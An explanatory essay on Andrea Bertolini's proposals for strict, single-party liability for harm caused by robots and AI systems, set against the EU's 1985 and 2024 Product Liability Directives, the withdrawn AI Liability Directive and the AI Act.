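# Andrea Bertolini and EURA's risk-management approach to liability for AI and robots

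## Bertolini, EURA and the limits of product liability

Andrea Bertolini, an Italian scholar of private law, studies who should pay when a robot or an AI system injures someone or damages their property. He argues that legislators should pick one party in advance, the one best placed to manage the risk, and make that party compensate the victim whether or not it did anything wrong. He has developed this idea since 2013, mostly within European Union law, where the main liability rules date from 1985 and were written with products like hairdryers in mind.

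Bertolini is associate professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and has law degrees from Pisa and Yale. He directs EURA, the school's Centre of Excellence on the Regulation of Robotics and AI. The centre grew out of the EU's Jean Monnet programme, which funds university teaching and research on European integration, though EURA now lists that funding as past. His research covers liability, product certification, insurance, and how machines can manipulate or deceive their users.

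The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee has twice asked Bertolini for a study of who should pay for harm from AI. Both studies are titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. The first, from July 2020, argued for separate rules for different kinds of technology (Bertolini, 2020). The second reviewed the laws that the EU had since passed or proposed and found them inadequate (Bertolini, 2025). Both start by criticising existing law.

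### One crash, four kinds of claim

Suppose a car that can drive itself part of the time leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked car. What can the owner of the parked car do?

Under fault-based liability, which exists in every EU country, the owner of the parked car has to show that somebody was careless, perhaps that the driver ignored a signal to take back the wheel. Contractual liability requires an agreement made before the accident, so it does not help that owner, who has no contract with anyone involved. It may help the buyer of the self-driving car, who can complain to the dealer that the car does not do what the contract promised. Strict liability does not require carelessness. Where national law makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, the keeper pays for the damage the car did, however well anyone drove.

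Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. The claimant must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went on sale. A computer that will not switch on is not defective in this sense, because it endangers nobody.

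The directive also gives manufacturers a development-risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states could opt out of this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so completely. Bertolini objects that the defence reintroduces fault with the burden of proof reversed, since the manufacturer avoids liability by showing that it could not have done better.

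That describes the defence fairly, but whether it is an objection depends on the purpose of liability. If liability exists to encourage care, excusing careful producers makes some sense. Bertolini thinks safety regulation and concern for reputation encourage care better than lawsuits do, so he judges a liability rule by whether victims are compensated. The defence does badly on that test because it leaves the loss with a victim who could not have prevented it either and did not profit from the product.

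### Do few lawsuits mean unpaid victims?

Bertolini argues that the directive leaves too many victims without compensation, mainly because claims are expensive to prove. Proving a design defect takes experts and data, and the manufacturer usually has the data. In the crash above, the claimant might prove that a sensor failed and still lose, because the manufacturer can reply that the car copes with a failed sensor by handing control back to the driver, and that the driver reacted badly. Few people would bring such a claim over a dented bumper. Yet Bertolini expects claims of this size to multiply, because when a machine takes over a task from a person, what used to be that person's mistake becomes a question of whether the product was defective. The drafters in 1985 were thinking of the occasional faulty item from a production line, and they left everyday accidents to other rules.

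Bertolini's evidence comes from an evaluation of the directive that the European Commission published in 2018. Consultants had searched for product liability claims in national courts from 2000 to 2016 and found 798. Raw materials accounted for 21 per cent of the claims and pharmaceuticals for 16 per cent, the two largest shares. The consultants reported that in around a fifth of cases the claimant relied on the directive but the court awarded compensation on another legal basis, mostly contract law. The Commission concluded that the directive was working, partly because the parties settled most disputes out of court. Bertolini drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that "few claims for damages does not mean that few damages occurred".

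The numbers he quotes match the evaluation, but they are less certain than his account suggests. The 798 cases are only the ones researchers found. The French databases left out first-instance judgments, others were patchy, and the evaluation itself warns of an undercount. The breakdown by product adds up to only 547 claims. Bertolini reads the clustering of claims as a sign that the directive serves businesses and victims with a lot at stake, and seldom helps consumers with complicated products. But vehicles came third, with 83 claims compared with 88 for pharmaceuticals, and cars are among the most complicated consumer products. His guess that companies brought most of the raw-materials claims against other companies also fits poorly with a directive that covers damage only to property for private use.

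Claimants were compensated in the fifth of cases decided on another basis. These cases are decent evidence for another of Bertolini's complaints, that the directive never gave Europe one uniform rule, but they do little to show that victims went uncompensated.

Bertolini argues that safer products are unlikely to explain the low number of European cases. American courts apply broadly similar law and handle tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, and in a global economy European goods can hardly be that much safer. He attributes the difference to American class actions, damages awards that exceed the loss, and lawyers who take a share of the winnings. The comparison is convincing evidence that the number of lawsuits does not track safety. It does not show what the right number would be, and Bertolini does not want Europe to match the American one.

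Settlements account for part of the gap. The evaluation put the share of claims resolved in court at 32 per cent and by direct negotiation at 46 per cent. If the 798 represent that 32 per cent, there were roughly 2,500 claims in seventeen years. Even several times that number would be tiny for a population of around half a billion. Settlements are also mostly confidential, so nobody knows how much of their loss the victims who settled recovered.

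Those who did sue won about 60 per cent of the time (476 of the 798). Bertolini considers this low and blames the difficulty of proving defect and causation. The win rate is weak evidence for this, since people with weak cases tend not to sue. The group that matters most for his diagnosis is the people who suffered harm and never claimed, and no one has counted them, so the statistics are consistent with his diagnosis but don't prove it. His argument rests mainly on comparing the cost of suing with the amount a small claim is worth.

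### The hard drive

Bertolini works through that calculation using the example of a defective external hard drive. The drive fails, the owner loses the files on it, and it overheats and damages the computer next to it.

The owner may get nothing for the files, because the 1985 directive compensates damage to property and member states differ on whether data are property. The directive covers the damage to the computer, but not if it comes to less than 500 euros. If it comes to slightly more, the claim is not worth bringing, because the owner would need an expert to identify the defect in the drive and show that it harmed the computer. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, in this case the drive, which is quite possibly the most valuable thing lost. The owner can ask the shop to repair, replace or refund the drive under consumer sales law, but bears the rest of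 the loss.

The last exclusion matters more as the product gets more expensive. In a 2016 case that Bertolini cites, a camper van worth over 70,000 euros caught fire, and Italy's highest civil court held that the owner could claim at most for the belongings inside. The same problem arises when a self-driving car crashes into a guard rail and is wrecked.

The directive's 500-euro threshold was meant to keep small losses out of court. Bertolini argues that these losses add up. If a manufacturer's products do a little damage to a great many people, it does not have to pay for that damage, so the law gives it an advantage over a more careful competitor that spent money on prevention.

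A real case from Bulgaria came close to his example. The claimant wanted about 800 euros for data lost on an external hard disk, and the Commission's consultants found no other claim under the directive that concerned data alone. The claim failed on more basic grounds than the ones Bertolini lists. The claimant could not prove that the files had been on the disk before it broke, or what losing them had cost, so a more generous rule on data would not have helped.

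### What the 2024 directive changed

In October 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive that counts software as a product. This settles an old argument about whether product liability rules cover AI without a physical body. The directive also changes the position of the hard drive's owner.

| Obstacle | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost files | Recovery doubtful | Recoverable, unless the files were for professional use |
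| Damage to the computer below 500 euros | No claim | Claim, with no minimum |
| The drive itself | Excluded | Still excluded |
| Proving defect and causal link | Up to the owner | Still up to the owner, with help from disclosure orders and presumptions |
| A defect nobody could have discovered | Manufacturer escapes, unless the member state opted out | Defence kept |

A claimant who can present a plausible case may ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product violated mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.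 The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

So the owner now has a claim for most of the loss, but Bertolini doubts that it is worth bringing. The claimant has to litigate to get a disclosure order, and a manufacturer that loses can then hand over more documents than the claimant can manage. The presumption for complex cases depends on vague terms, so on identical facts a lenient judge could hold the manufacturer liable on little more than proof of damage, while a strict one could dismiss the claim. Companies cannot easily insure against that uncertainty. He adds that the presumptions mostly codify what courts were already doing. This criticism seems a little harsh, since a practice that some national courts had developed now binds all the others.

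His larger objection is that the EU left the foundations of product liability unchanged. It kept both the development-risk defence and the defect test, which he thinks is a problem because judging a product by the safety people may expect of it is not very different from judging whether its maker was negligent. The test also covers safety but not performance. A scanner that short-circuits and burns a patient is unsafe, but on his reading, diagnostic software that overlooks a tumour has only performed badly, and the victim would depend on a judge willing to stretch the definition of a defect.

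That distinction is less firm than Bertolini makes it. A smoke alarm that stays silent has also merely failed to perform, and when a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the 2024 directive requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Lawyers will argue about whether diagnostic software is such a product, but the claimant has a stronger case than Bertolini allows.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Since claims under it expire ten years after a product goes into circulation, courts will apply the old rules well into the 2030s.

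### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion to product liability law. It would have covered claims against anyone whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm, including businesses that use such systems. Claimants would still have sued under their own country's existing fault rules, but with the procedural help of a presumption about causation and disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

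Under the presumption, the claimant had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach probably influenced what the AI system did, and that what the system did caused the damage. The court would then presume that the breach caused the system's behaviour.

Bertolini finds this close to circular. To use the presumption in the case of the crash, the owner of the parked car must first prove that the driving system, not the human at the wheel, took the car off the road. That is the hardest thing to prove, and even then the defendant can rebut the presumption. The criticism is strong where a person and a machine share a task, but weaker where the machine acts alone. If software rejects a job application, everyone can see that its output did the damage. The hidden link is between the developer's carelessness and that output, and the court would have presumed that link.

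He also thought the proposal would fit badly with the national laws it relied on. It treated fault as the breach of a rule of conduct, which is roughly how German law defines it. Elsewhere, and especially in medical malpractice, courts ask whether the particular doctor could have known and done better. If a doctor follows a diagnostic program's instructions exactly and the patient is harmed, the doctor has done nothing wrong under the proposal's test but may well have been negligent under the traditional one. Bertolini could not see how judges in 27 countries would reconcile the two tests in the same way, and he expected claimants to avoid the directive and use whatever national rule was simpler.

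The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so that October. Many members of the Parliament objected, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. Bertolini, whose study came out between those dates, considered adopting the text unchanged even worse than dropping it; he wanted strict liability for high-risk systems instead. The product liability directive is now the main EU-wide means of holding a company liable for an accident involving an AI system it built. Bertolini expects member states to fill the gap with their own laws, as Germany has already done for automated driving.

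## Sorting robots and AI by function and use

The 2024 directive still applies one test of defect to every product, from hairdryers to diagnostic software. Bertolini has argued since 2013 that no single liability rule suits such a wide range of products, and he began his argument by examining the word "robot".

In *Robots as Products*, Bertolini started with dictionary definitions of "robot". Merriam-Webster describes a machine that looks like a human being and walks or talks, which excludes robot vacuum cleaners. The Oxford English Dictionary also includes search engines' web-crawling software and, in South African usage, traffic lights. Engineers define robots more precisely but contradict one another.

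His own deliberately broad definition describes a robot as a machine that may have a physical body or be only software. A person may control it directly, supervise it, or leave it to act alone. It performs simple or complex tasks to achieve a result set by its user, creator or programmer, and it may have to choose among options that nobody fixed in advance. It may also work with people in various ways.

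Nearly every part of that definition offers an alternative, so it excludes very little and covers both surgical robots and web crawlers. Bertolini meant it only as a description, because it could not be used to decide who should pay for an accident. He preferred to sort robots by their physical form, autonomy, function, environment and interaction with people, and then to study each kind separately. In 2012, Christophe Leroux and colleagues had instead looked for legal rules that could apply to most robots.

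The paper came out of RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project coordinated by Sant'Anna. In its 2014 guidelines, the RoboLaw team, which included Bertolini, examined driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and care robots one by one. Prostheses illustrate why separate treatment is useful. A UN convention commits states to promoting technology for people with disabilities, yet few people need a robotic hand, so insurers have little data and little business to gain. Bertolini later suggested that such devices might deserve especially favourable liability rules to help more people get them, an argument that would be hard to make for cars.

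### Three steps and five criteria

In his 2020 study, Bertolini turned this practice into a method for legislators. They should first identify a class of applications that use similar technology and raise similar legal and social concerns. They should then examine the law that already applies to that class and the incentives it gives each party. They should propose a new rule only where the existing law fails, so most applications would need no new law.

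Besides the technology itself, he gives legislators five criteria:

- what people use the application for
- which fundamental rights it threatens or serves
- who uses it and benefits from it, and whether they are professionals
- how large the market is and where it might fail
- whether insurers are likely to offer suitable cover

Bertolini's classes can depend more on how a robot is used than on its technology. He puts three kinds of factory robot in one class: robots that work alongside people, robots that move around by themselves, and exoskeletons, which workers wear. They have little in common mechanically. But businesses buy all of them, trained workers use them in places closed to the public, and workplace insurance already covers injuries, so he recommends no reform. Someone who buys an exoskeleton for personal use, even the same model, would face the usual difficulties of suing a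 manufacturer.

The five criteria separate even drones and driverless cars, which look like a more natural pair because both move through public space with some autonomy and can injure strangers. A drone flies under aviation rules, while a car uses the road alongside other drivers and often leaves some of the driving to its owner. Both can kill, but a drone with a camera also threatens privacy. Drones usually have an operator, whom EU law already makes responsible for a safe flight, while Bertolini expects private individuals to own most driverless cars. He also worries that differing national rules will split the European car market. Insurance is compulsory for car owners and commercial drone operators, but for cars it does not settle who bears which risk when the driver, the software company and the network provider may all have contributed to a crash.

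Bertolini therefore reached different conclusions about drones and driverless cars. Most member states already had strict liability for drones, so common EU rules would be useful but not urgent. Driverless cars needed new EU legislation. He would hold the operator liable for a drone, and the producer or owner liable for a car.

That contrast depends heavily on private ownership. A company running a fleet of robotaxis is a professional operator, and by Bertolini's criteria it has more in common with a drone company than with a motorist. He mentions such services as an exception. If they become common, legislators will have to divide the class because of the change in business model, even though the cars are the same.

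### Technology neutrality

European lawmakers often favour technology neutrality, the principle that the same rule should apply to all technologies. Bertolini accepts some versions of this principle, such as setting a safety target and letting companies choose how to meet it, but he objects to using the principle to justify a single liability rule for all AI.

Bertolini's main argument is that the law already treats road accidents, medical malpractice and nuclear power separately, because legislators want different things from drivers, doctors and power companies. AI will be used in all of these fields, and a general AI rule would override these distinctions merely because people had started using a new tool.

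He also doubts that anyone can define AI well enough for the purpose. A definition based on autonomy or learning would include a self-learning toothbrush but might miss a dangerous technique invented later. He argues that a rule that formally covers everything is used only when a claim is worth bringing, as he believes happened with the 1985 directive.

The usual reply is that general rules adapt. Bertolini notes that business associations made this case when the Commission reviewed that directive. They argued that automation and complicated supply chains were nothing new, and that only completely autonomous systems such as self-driving cars might need new rules. France's general rule on fault dates from the Napoleonic Code, and courts have applied it to machines that its drafters could not have imagined. Separate laws also create disputes about what each one covers, such as whether a delivery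 robot on the pavement is a vehicle. If the robot belongs to no class, none of the special rules help the person it knocks over.

In 2025 Bertolini answered that the supposedly neutral product liability directive had needed reform to cope with new technology, and that legislators often replace general rules with special ones where the incentives are wrong. Both points are true, but the general rules remain as a fallback, and his method relies on them for every class he would leave alone. So the disagreement is about how many special rules are worth having. Bertolini admits that writing many separate laws takes time and money, and that too many layers of legislation are hard to coordinate, but he expects each debate to be shorter because legislators would be discussing something specific.

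### The Expert Group's two tiers

The European Commission's Expert Group on liability and new technologies, which reported in 2019, agreed that no single solution would fit every technology. It sorted technologies by risk instead of by class.

As Bertolini describes the scheme, operators would be strictly liable for technology that works in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm, and would often have to carry insurance. The Group judged how significant the harm was by its potential frequency and severity. Strict liability would cover vehicles and drones, but generally not smart-home devices and perhaps not surgical or industrial robots. For all other technology, operators would be liable only if they were careless in choosing, operating, monitoring or maintaining it. Producers would remain liable for defects in both cases.

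Bertolini calls the threshold circular. The Group did not specify what amount or frequency of damage would count as significant, so in effect a technology is high-risk if the legislator thinks it is. The Group was advising legislators, who can turn a vague standard into a list, so this flaw is less serious than it would be in a rule for judges to apply. The European Parliament proposed such a list in October 2020, and Bertolini later wrote that the list could have given more certainty than the test the EU eventually adopted.

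He also argues that nobody has the data to calculate these risks. In 2020 driverless cars had not driven far enough to establish that they were safer than human drivers, and a machine that changes after its sale is even harder to assess. Robotaxis have driven much farther since then, but legislators will lack data on the next new machine too. Bertolini's own method has the same problem, because insurers also need data. He suggests compensation funds for cases where insurers cannot offer cover.

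The tests of movement and public space seem arbitrary to Bertolini. A faulty heating sensor can injure people at home, and trading or diagnostic software can do severe damage without moving. In a factory, the movement test might impose strict liability for a robot that drives around but not for a fast-moving arm bolted to the floor. The public-space test has a better rationale than he allows, since passers-by have not agreed to the risk and usually have no contract with anyone responsible for the machine. He accepts part of this, but points out that visitors to a private building may not know about the risks there either.

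His best objection is that the Group's scheme would give the easier rule to people with large losses, who have a reason to sue even if they must prove fault, and often leave small claims with the harder one. In one of his examples, a sensor leaves the air conditioning at full power while a family is away for the summer. The family comes home to a huge electricity bill and perhaps a broken system, and is no better placed to sue than the owner of the hard drive.

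Still, the Group's priorities have some merit, because a person with life-changing injuries has far more to lose from a failed lawsuit than the family with the electricity bill. Bertolini himself says that strict liability alone would not make small claims worth bringing if the victim still had to pay an expert to prove causation. He would choose the liability rule by looking at whether several regimes overlap, whether victims can afford to sue, and whether society wants the technology to spread.

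### The move to high-risk systems

Five years later, in the 2025 study, Bertolini proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems as a category without giving up on the class-by-class approach. He first set out that approach and praised its precision, then offered the high-risk category as an alternative that may serve a similar purpose.

The high-risk category comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs outside certification, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, including employment and law enforcement.

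Bertolini uses this category because the AI Act has set a direction for European technology law that is hard to change, and because liability law would be more coherent if it used the Act's terms. These are sensible reasons for a legislator who has to build on existing law, but they do not answer the objections he raised in 2020. He says himself that the Act does not group systems by any measurable level of risk. In his example, two similar industrial robots both use AI to avoid obstacles. If only one of them needs outside certification, only that one is high-risk, and under his proposal a person injured by the other would have a weaker claim.

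He attaches two conditions. The first is an official procedure to certify whether a system is high-risk, because the Act requires several uncertain judgements and lets a provider document its reasons for deciding that a listed system is not high-risk. Without certification, a judge might have to settle the question after an accident. Certification would deal with much of the circularity he complained about.

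The second is that the EU should not write a separate, milder rule for all remaining AI. The Act's definition of AI is so broad that such a rule could displace much of national liability law. This keeps the smart toothbrush out of the new regime, but also the family with the air conditioning, unless their sensor somehow counts as high-risk. The family would have to rely on product liability and national law, which Bertolini considers inadequate for small claims. On this point, the 2025 proposal is open to the same criticism as the Expert Group's.

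A liability regime written now would also depend on a high-risk category that regulators and courts have yet to apply. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The obligations for the eight listed areas are unchanged but now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products follow in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

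### One system, many uses

Sorting by use is harder when a single system has many uses. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can summarise a contract, suggest a diagnosis or write a birthday poem. The AI Act regulates these models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's short guide to the law, *AI Act* (2025).

An example from the 2020 study suggests that Bertolini might classify systems with many uses by their application. Facial recognition is fairly harmless when it unlocks a phone and threatening when a government uses it for mass surveillance, even if the algorithm is the same. On this approach, a company that uses a language model to rank job applicants is running a recruitment system, whatever else the model can do. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on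 the provider's obligations, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

Sorting by use works well enough when a business chooses one use and sells a product for it. One flaw in a model might then cause accidents that fall under several liability regimes, but that is already true of a faulty electric motor used in both lawnmowers and hospital beds.

Personal agents are harder to classify. These programs carry out tasks for their user, with access to things like email and a bank account. In one afternoon an agent might answer the landlord, move some savings and reorder a prescription. Bertolini wants everyone to know before an accident who will pay, but if the agent ordered the wrong dose, lawyers would be arguing afterwards about whether to class it as a shopping accident or a medical one.

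Legislators could instead treat personal agents as a class of their own. Bertolini took a similar approach to factory robots, grouping quite different machines because the same kinds of people bought and used them in the same setting. Agents also have some things in common, since their users are mostly consumers and a company usually runs the service. But their mistakes range from a missed dinner reservation to an emptied bank account, and the rights at stake vary just as much. A class that covered everything an agent can do would be close to the general AI rule that Bertolini rejects.

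## Making one party answer to the victim

After choosing a class of applications, legislators must decide who pays for the harm it causes. Bertolini recommends the party best placed to identify the risk, reduce it through its own choices, and manage what remains, ideally by spreading the cost through insurance or a fund. He calls this the risk-management approach and would make the chosen party strictly liable.

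He also wants this party to be the only one the victim has to deal with, an arrangement he calls a one-stop shop. In one of his examples, a partly automated car runs over a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The cause might lie with the driver, the owner, the producer, a company that rents out the car, the internet provider that connects it, or the operator of a smart road. If the pedestrian sues one of them, the judge may find that another was responsible. Suing all six is expensive, which may deter the pedestrian from suing at all. Bertolini uses the term alternative causation for this problem, in which any of several parties may have caused the harm and nobody can show which.

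With a one-stop shop, the parties argue about what caused the accident after the victim has been paid. The party that paid can seek recourse, which means recovering the money from whoever contributed to the accident. It can also agree with its suppliers in advance how to divide such costs, or buy insurance and add the premium to its prices. The party that pays the victim therefore often doesn't bear the loss in the end.

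Bertolini's model is EU consumer sales law, which lets the owner of the faulty hard drive go back to the shop. The shop almost certainly did not cause the fault, but it can claim from the manufacturer, with which it already does business. He believes that many people buy in Europe rather than more cheaply elsewhere because they value this guarantee, and he expects easy compensation to build similar trust in AI. The comparison works better for the procedure than for the sums involved. A shop normally risks the price of what it sold, while whoever is liable for a driverless car may have to pay for decades of an injured person's care.

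### The faulty sensor

Bertolini applies the same reasoning to a small accident. An autonomous car's sensor fails, and the car bumps into the one in front, denting both. He gives no amounts, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose the repairs cost 900 euros for the car in front and 1,100 euros for the autonomous car. To prove that the sensor was defective and caused the collision, the driver in front needs a lawyer and an engineer, who together charge 6,000 euros. Suppose also that the loser repays the winner's costs. Even ignoring the other side's costs, the driver would gain 900 euros by winning and lose 6,000 by losing, so would have to be about 87 per cent sure of winning for the claim to be worthwhile.

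If the producer were strictly liable for both cars' repairs, it could add the expense to the price of its cars. With 50,000 cars on the road and 200 accidents of this kind in a year, it would pay 400,000 euros, or 8 euros per car. If the same sensor caused every accident, the producer would have a 400,000-euro claim against the supplier and could easily afford an engineer to prove the defect. Without strict liability, the 200 drivers in front would have spent a total of 1.2 million euros to prove the same defect 200 times.

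The example somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because motor insurance already provides part of it. EU law requires car owners to insure against damage to others, and an insurer that has paid many similar claims can pursue the manufacturer. In many countries the driver in front would get the 900 euros without proving anything about sensors. But where motorists are liable only for carelessness, the insurer may owe nothing if the person in the autonomous car did nothing wrong. Product liability also excludes the 1,100 euros of damage to the autonomous car itself. Bertolini accepts that owners could insure their own cars against such losses, but objects that motorists would then be paying for the manufacturer's defects.

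### Insurance, funds and caps

Bertolini favours compulsory insurance for risks that insurers have the data to assess, not for every technology. If a technology is new or has few users, insurers may be unable to set a sensible premium, and a duty to insure could keep the technology off the market. In some of these cases he would consider an automatic compensation fund, which pays victims without establishing fault. The money could come from fees on producers, service providers or users, or from public spending.

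Such funds usually come with a cap on compensation. Bertolini accepts caps if legislators set them separately for each class, in proportion to its risks. A cap set far too low would leave badly injured people without an effective remedy, and might be unconstitutional. He sees no need to cap compensation for drone accidents, because they are unlikely to be catastrophic. He suggests a fund for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drones, with insurers contributing part of their premiums, as they do for road accidents.

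One drawback of funds is that if every producer pays the same fee, careless producers pay no more than careful ones. Fees could depend on each producer's accident record, but a fund is most useful where few such records exist.

### Four technologies

In his 2020 study, Bertolini applied the approach to four classes of technology.

| Class | Who should pay the victim | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
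| Industrial robots | Employer | No reform |
| Automated cars | Producer or owner | New EU law |
| Diagnostic AI | Hospital, or the system's producer or provider | Reform that shields doctors |
| Drones | Operator | Common EU rules useful but not urgent |

Industrial robots come closest to Bertolini's ideal, because workplace insurance pays injured workers whether the robot was defective or a colleague made a mistake. The employer can pursue a claim against the robot's supplier, since it has a contract with the supplier and enough technical knowledge, or it can negotiate better terms next time.

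A doctor who uses diagnostic AI may be sued for following a wrong diagnosis or for overruling a correct one. Bertolini fears that doctors will order tests and choose treatments mainly to protect themselves. The patient may also have no claim against the producer, because if the company said that its software was right 95 per cent of the time, a mistake within the other 5 per cent is probably not a defect. Bertolini would therefore make the hospital or the company behind the software liable. The doctor has the most control over the individual decision, so Bertolini is evidently giving more weight to who can spread the costs and to keeping doctors out of court.

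For cars, Bertolini's criteria do not identify a single liable party. He says it could be either the producer, who designs the driving system and can insure its cars as a fleet, or the owner, who can keep the software up to date and already has to buy insurance. He adds that the choice may affect which kind of car succeeds. If producers had to pay for every accident, they might prefer cars with no steering wheel, presumably because they would otherwise pay for human drivers' mistakes. If owners had to pay, self-driving might remain an option in cars that people can also drive.

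The criteria can exclude poor candidates, such as the internet provider, but choosing between the producer and the owner is a political decision about what cars should be like. This limits the method, though victims would still know whom to claim from once legislators had decided.

### A single operator for high-risk systems

In his 2025 proposal for high-risk AI systems, Bertolini makes the operator the liable party. He defines the operator as whoever controls the system and benefits from it by offering products or services.

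He adapted this from the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that asked the Commission to propose a regulation. Under its plan, operators of high-risk systems on an official list would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Their only defence would be force majeure, an exceptional event outside their control. For all other AI, the law would presume operators were at fault unless they proved they had taken proper care. The Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme as a way to fill gaps in insurance. Its draft capped compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property.

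Bertolini approves of the strictness but objects that one system could have several operators. The European Parliament distinguished between a frontend operator, who controls a risk connected with the system's use and benefits from that use, and a backend operator, who continuously defines the system's features and provides data and support. A victim could claim the full amount from either, and the two would then split the cost according to how much control each had.

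Lawyers call this joint and several liability, and Bertolini doubts that it helps when nobody knows what went wrong. It suits the textbook case in which two hunters fire at the same moment and one of them hits a third person. Both did the same dangerous thing, so making both liable seems fair. He contrasts this with a driver with bionic arms who dies when the car leaves the road. The driver may have made a mistake, an arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a maintenance company's technician may have serviced the arm badly. The company can argue that the risk it controlled had nothing to do with the crash.

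That reply would fail if companies were liable simply because they were operators. But Bertolini says they would then all insure against the same accidents, and prices would rise. He thinks the Parliament did not intend such liability, but the resolution's wording, "all operators should be jointly and severally liable", strongly suggests that it did. His point about duplicate insurance is therefore probably the more serious criticism.

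He proposes a single operator for each system, the last party to come into contact with the victim while using the system to provide a product or service. He would drop the Parliament's caps, because two million euros may be too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a crash involving several people. He would also let victims claim for damage to the AI system itself, and might excuse the operator if the victim was utterly reckless.

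Bertolini prefers another version, which makes both the provider and the deployer liable, because it matches the AI Act. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. He argues that victims would still know whom to sue, because they would only need to establish whether they were using a company's product themselves or another business was using the system when the harm occurred.

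The rule works in many cases. A misdiagnosed patient would claim from the hospital. Someone injured by a privately owned car would claim from its manufacturer, because a private motorist is not a deployer. So the rule would settle the choice between producer and owner that Bertolini left open in 2020, at least for any cars it covered.

A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi is a harder case. The taxi company is using the car professionally, but another company may have put its name on the driving system. Bertolini's idea of the last party in contact with the victim suggests that the taxi company should be liable, but a law that merely named both parties would leave this unsettled. He adds that legislators could make the two jointly and severally liable for extra protection. The pedestrian would then be unlikely to sue the wrong company, but there would be two defendants again, and probably two insurance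 policies for the same accident. Making the deployer liable whenever there is one, and otherwise the provider, would keep the one-stop shop.

For the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had not yet formally withdrawn, Bertolini set out four options, here from best to worst:

1. Rewrite the directive as a strict liability rule for high-risk systems.
2. Rewrite it as a fault-based rule for high-risk systems, with the burden of proof on the defendant.
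3. Withdraw it.
4. Adopt it unchanged.

Under the fault-based rule, defendants could escape liability by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. Bertolini considers this an acceptable compromise with "almost comparable results" to strict liability. The concession is surprising because he criticises the development-risk defence for reintroducing fault with the burden reversed. It suggests that he expects more benefit from having one clear rule across Europe than from abolishing fault.

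### Does liability make anyone more careful?

Bertolini's focus on compensation depends on his view that reputation and safety regulation do more than lawsuits to keep products safe. The European Parliament, by contrast, described liability as both a way to compensate people and an economic incentive to avoid harming them.

Bertolini cites *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. They argue that market forces and regulation already encourage makers of widely sold products to make them safe, so liability adds little. They also doubt that product liability is worth its legal costs for such products, partly because many victims already have insurance. Bertolini accepts their scepticism about deterrence but does not draw that conclusion. He could reply that his rule would remove much of the legal cost, but he would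 still have to show that it compensates people more cheaply than their own insurance does.

He also cites *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), in which the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a natural experiment in American aviation. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Those aircraft became roughly 14 per cent less likely to have accidents, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

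The study supports Bertolini only in part. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the study provides little evidence on whether liability improves the design of new ones. An AI company, by contrast, can often update its product long after the sale. The result also suggests that liability rules change how potential claimants behave. An owner who can count on compensation may be less careful, and Bertolini's possible exception for utterly reckless victims would not cover someone who merely puts off a software update.

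His own arguments rely on incentives too. He expects the choice between producer and owner as the liable party to influence whether cars have steering wheels, and he expects safer products to sell better once prices include the cost of accidents. Reputation also seems a weak safeguard against the small, scattered losses that worry him most, since few customers will hear about them.

In *Liability for Robots II* (2022), the economists Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi designed a rule specifically to give operators and victims a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to invest in safer robots. Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents in which nobody was negligent.

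The disadvantage is that someone has to decide whether the operator or the victim was negligent before anyone knows who pays. For a 900-euro repair, that inquiry could easily cost more than the damage. It is easier to justify after a fatal accident, when more is at stake and there is more to learn. Bertolini's approach could preserve some of the same incentives by compensating the victim first and examining everyone else's conduct during recourse, but only if someone actually seeks recourse.

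### Weak buyers and small firms

Recourse is easiest to imagine between companies of similar size. But a small clinic that uses diagnostic software from a very large company may have signed a contract that excludes the supplier's liability, and it may not be able to afford a lawsuit or find another supplier.

Bertolini replies that a business can combine many claims about the same fault and usually understands the technology better than the victims do. The business can also demand a lower price or change suppliers without going to court. He would put the right of recourse into the law, and he sees some value in requiring producers to provide information. These arguments are strong for a car company that has paid for 200 identical collisions, but much weaker for a clinic with one injured patient and only one possible supplier.

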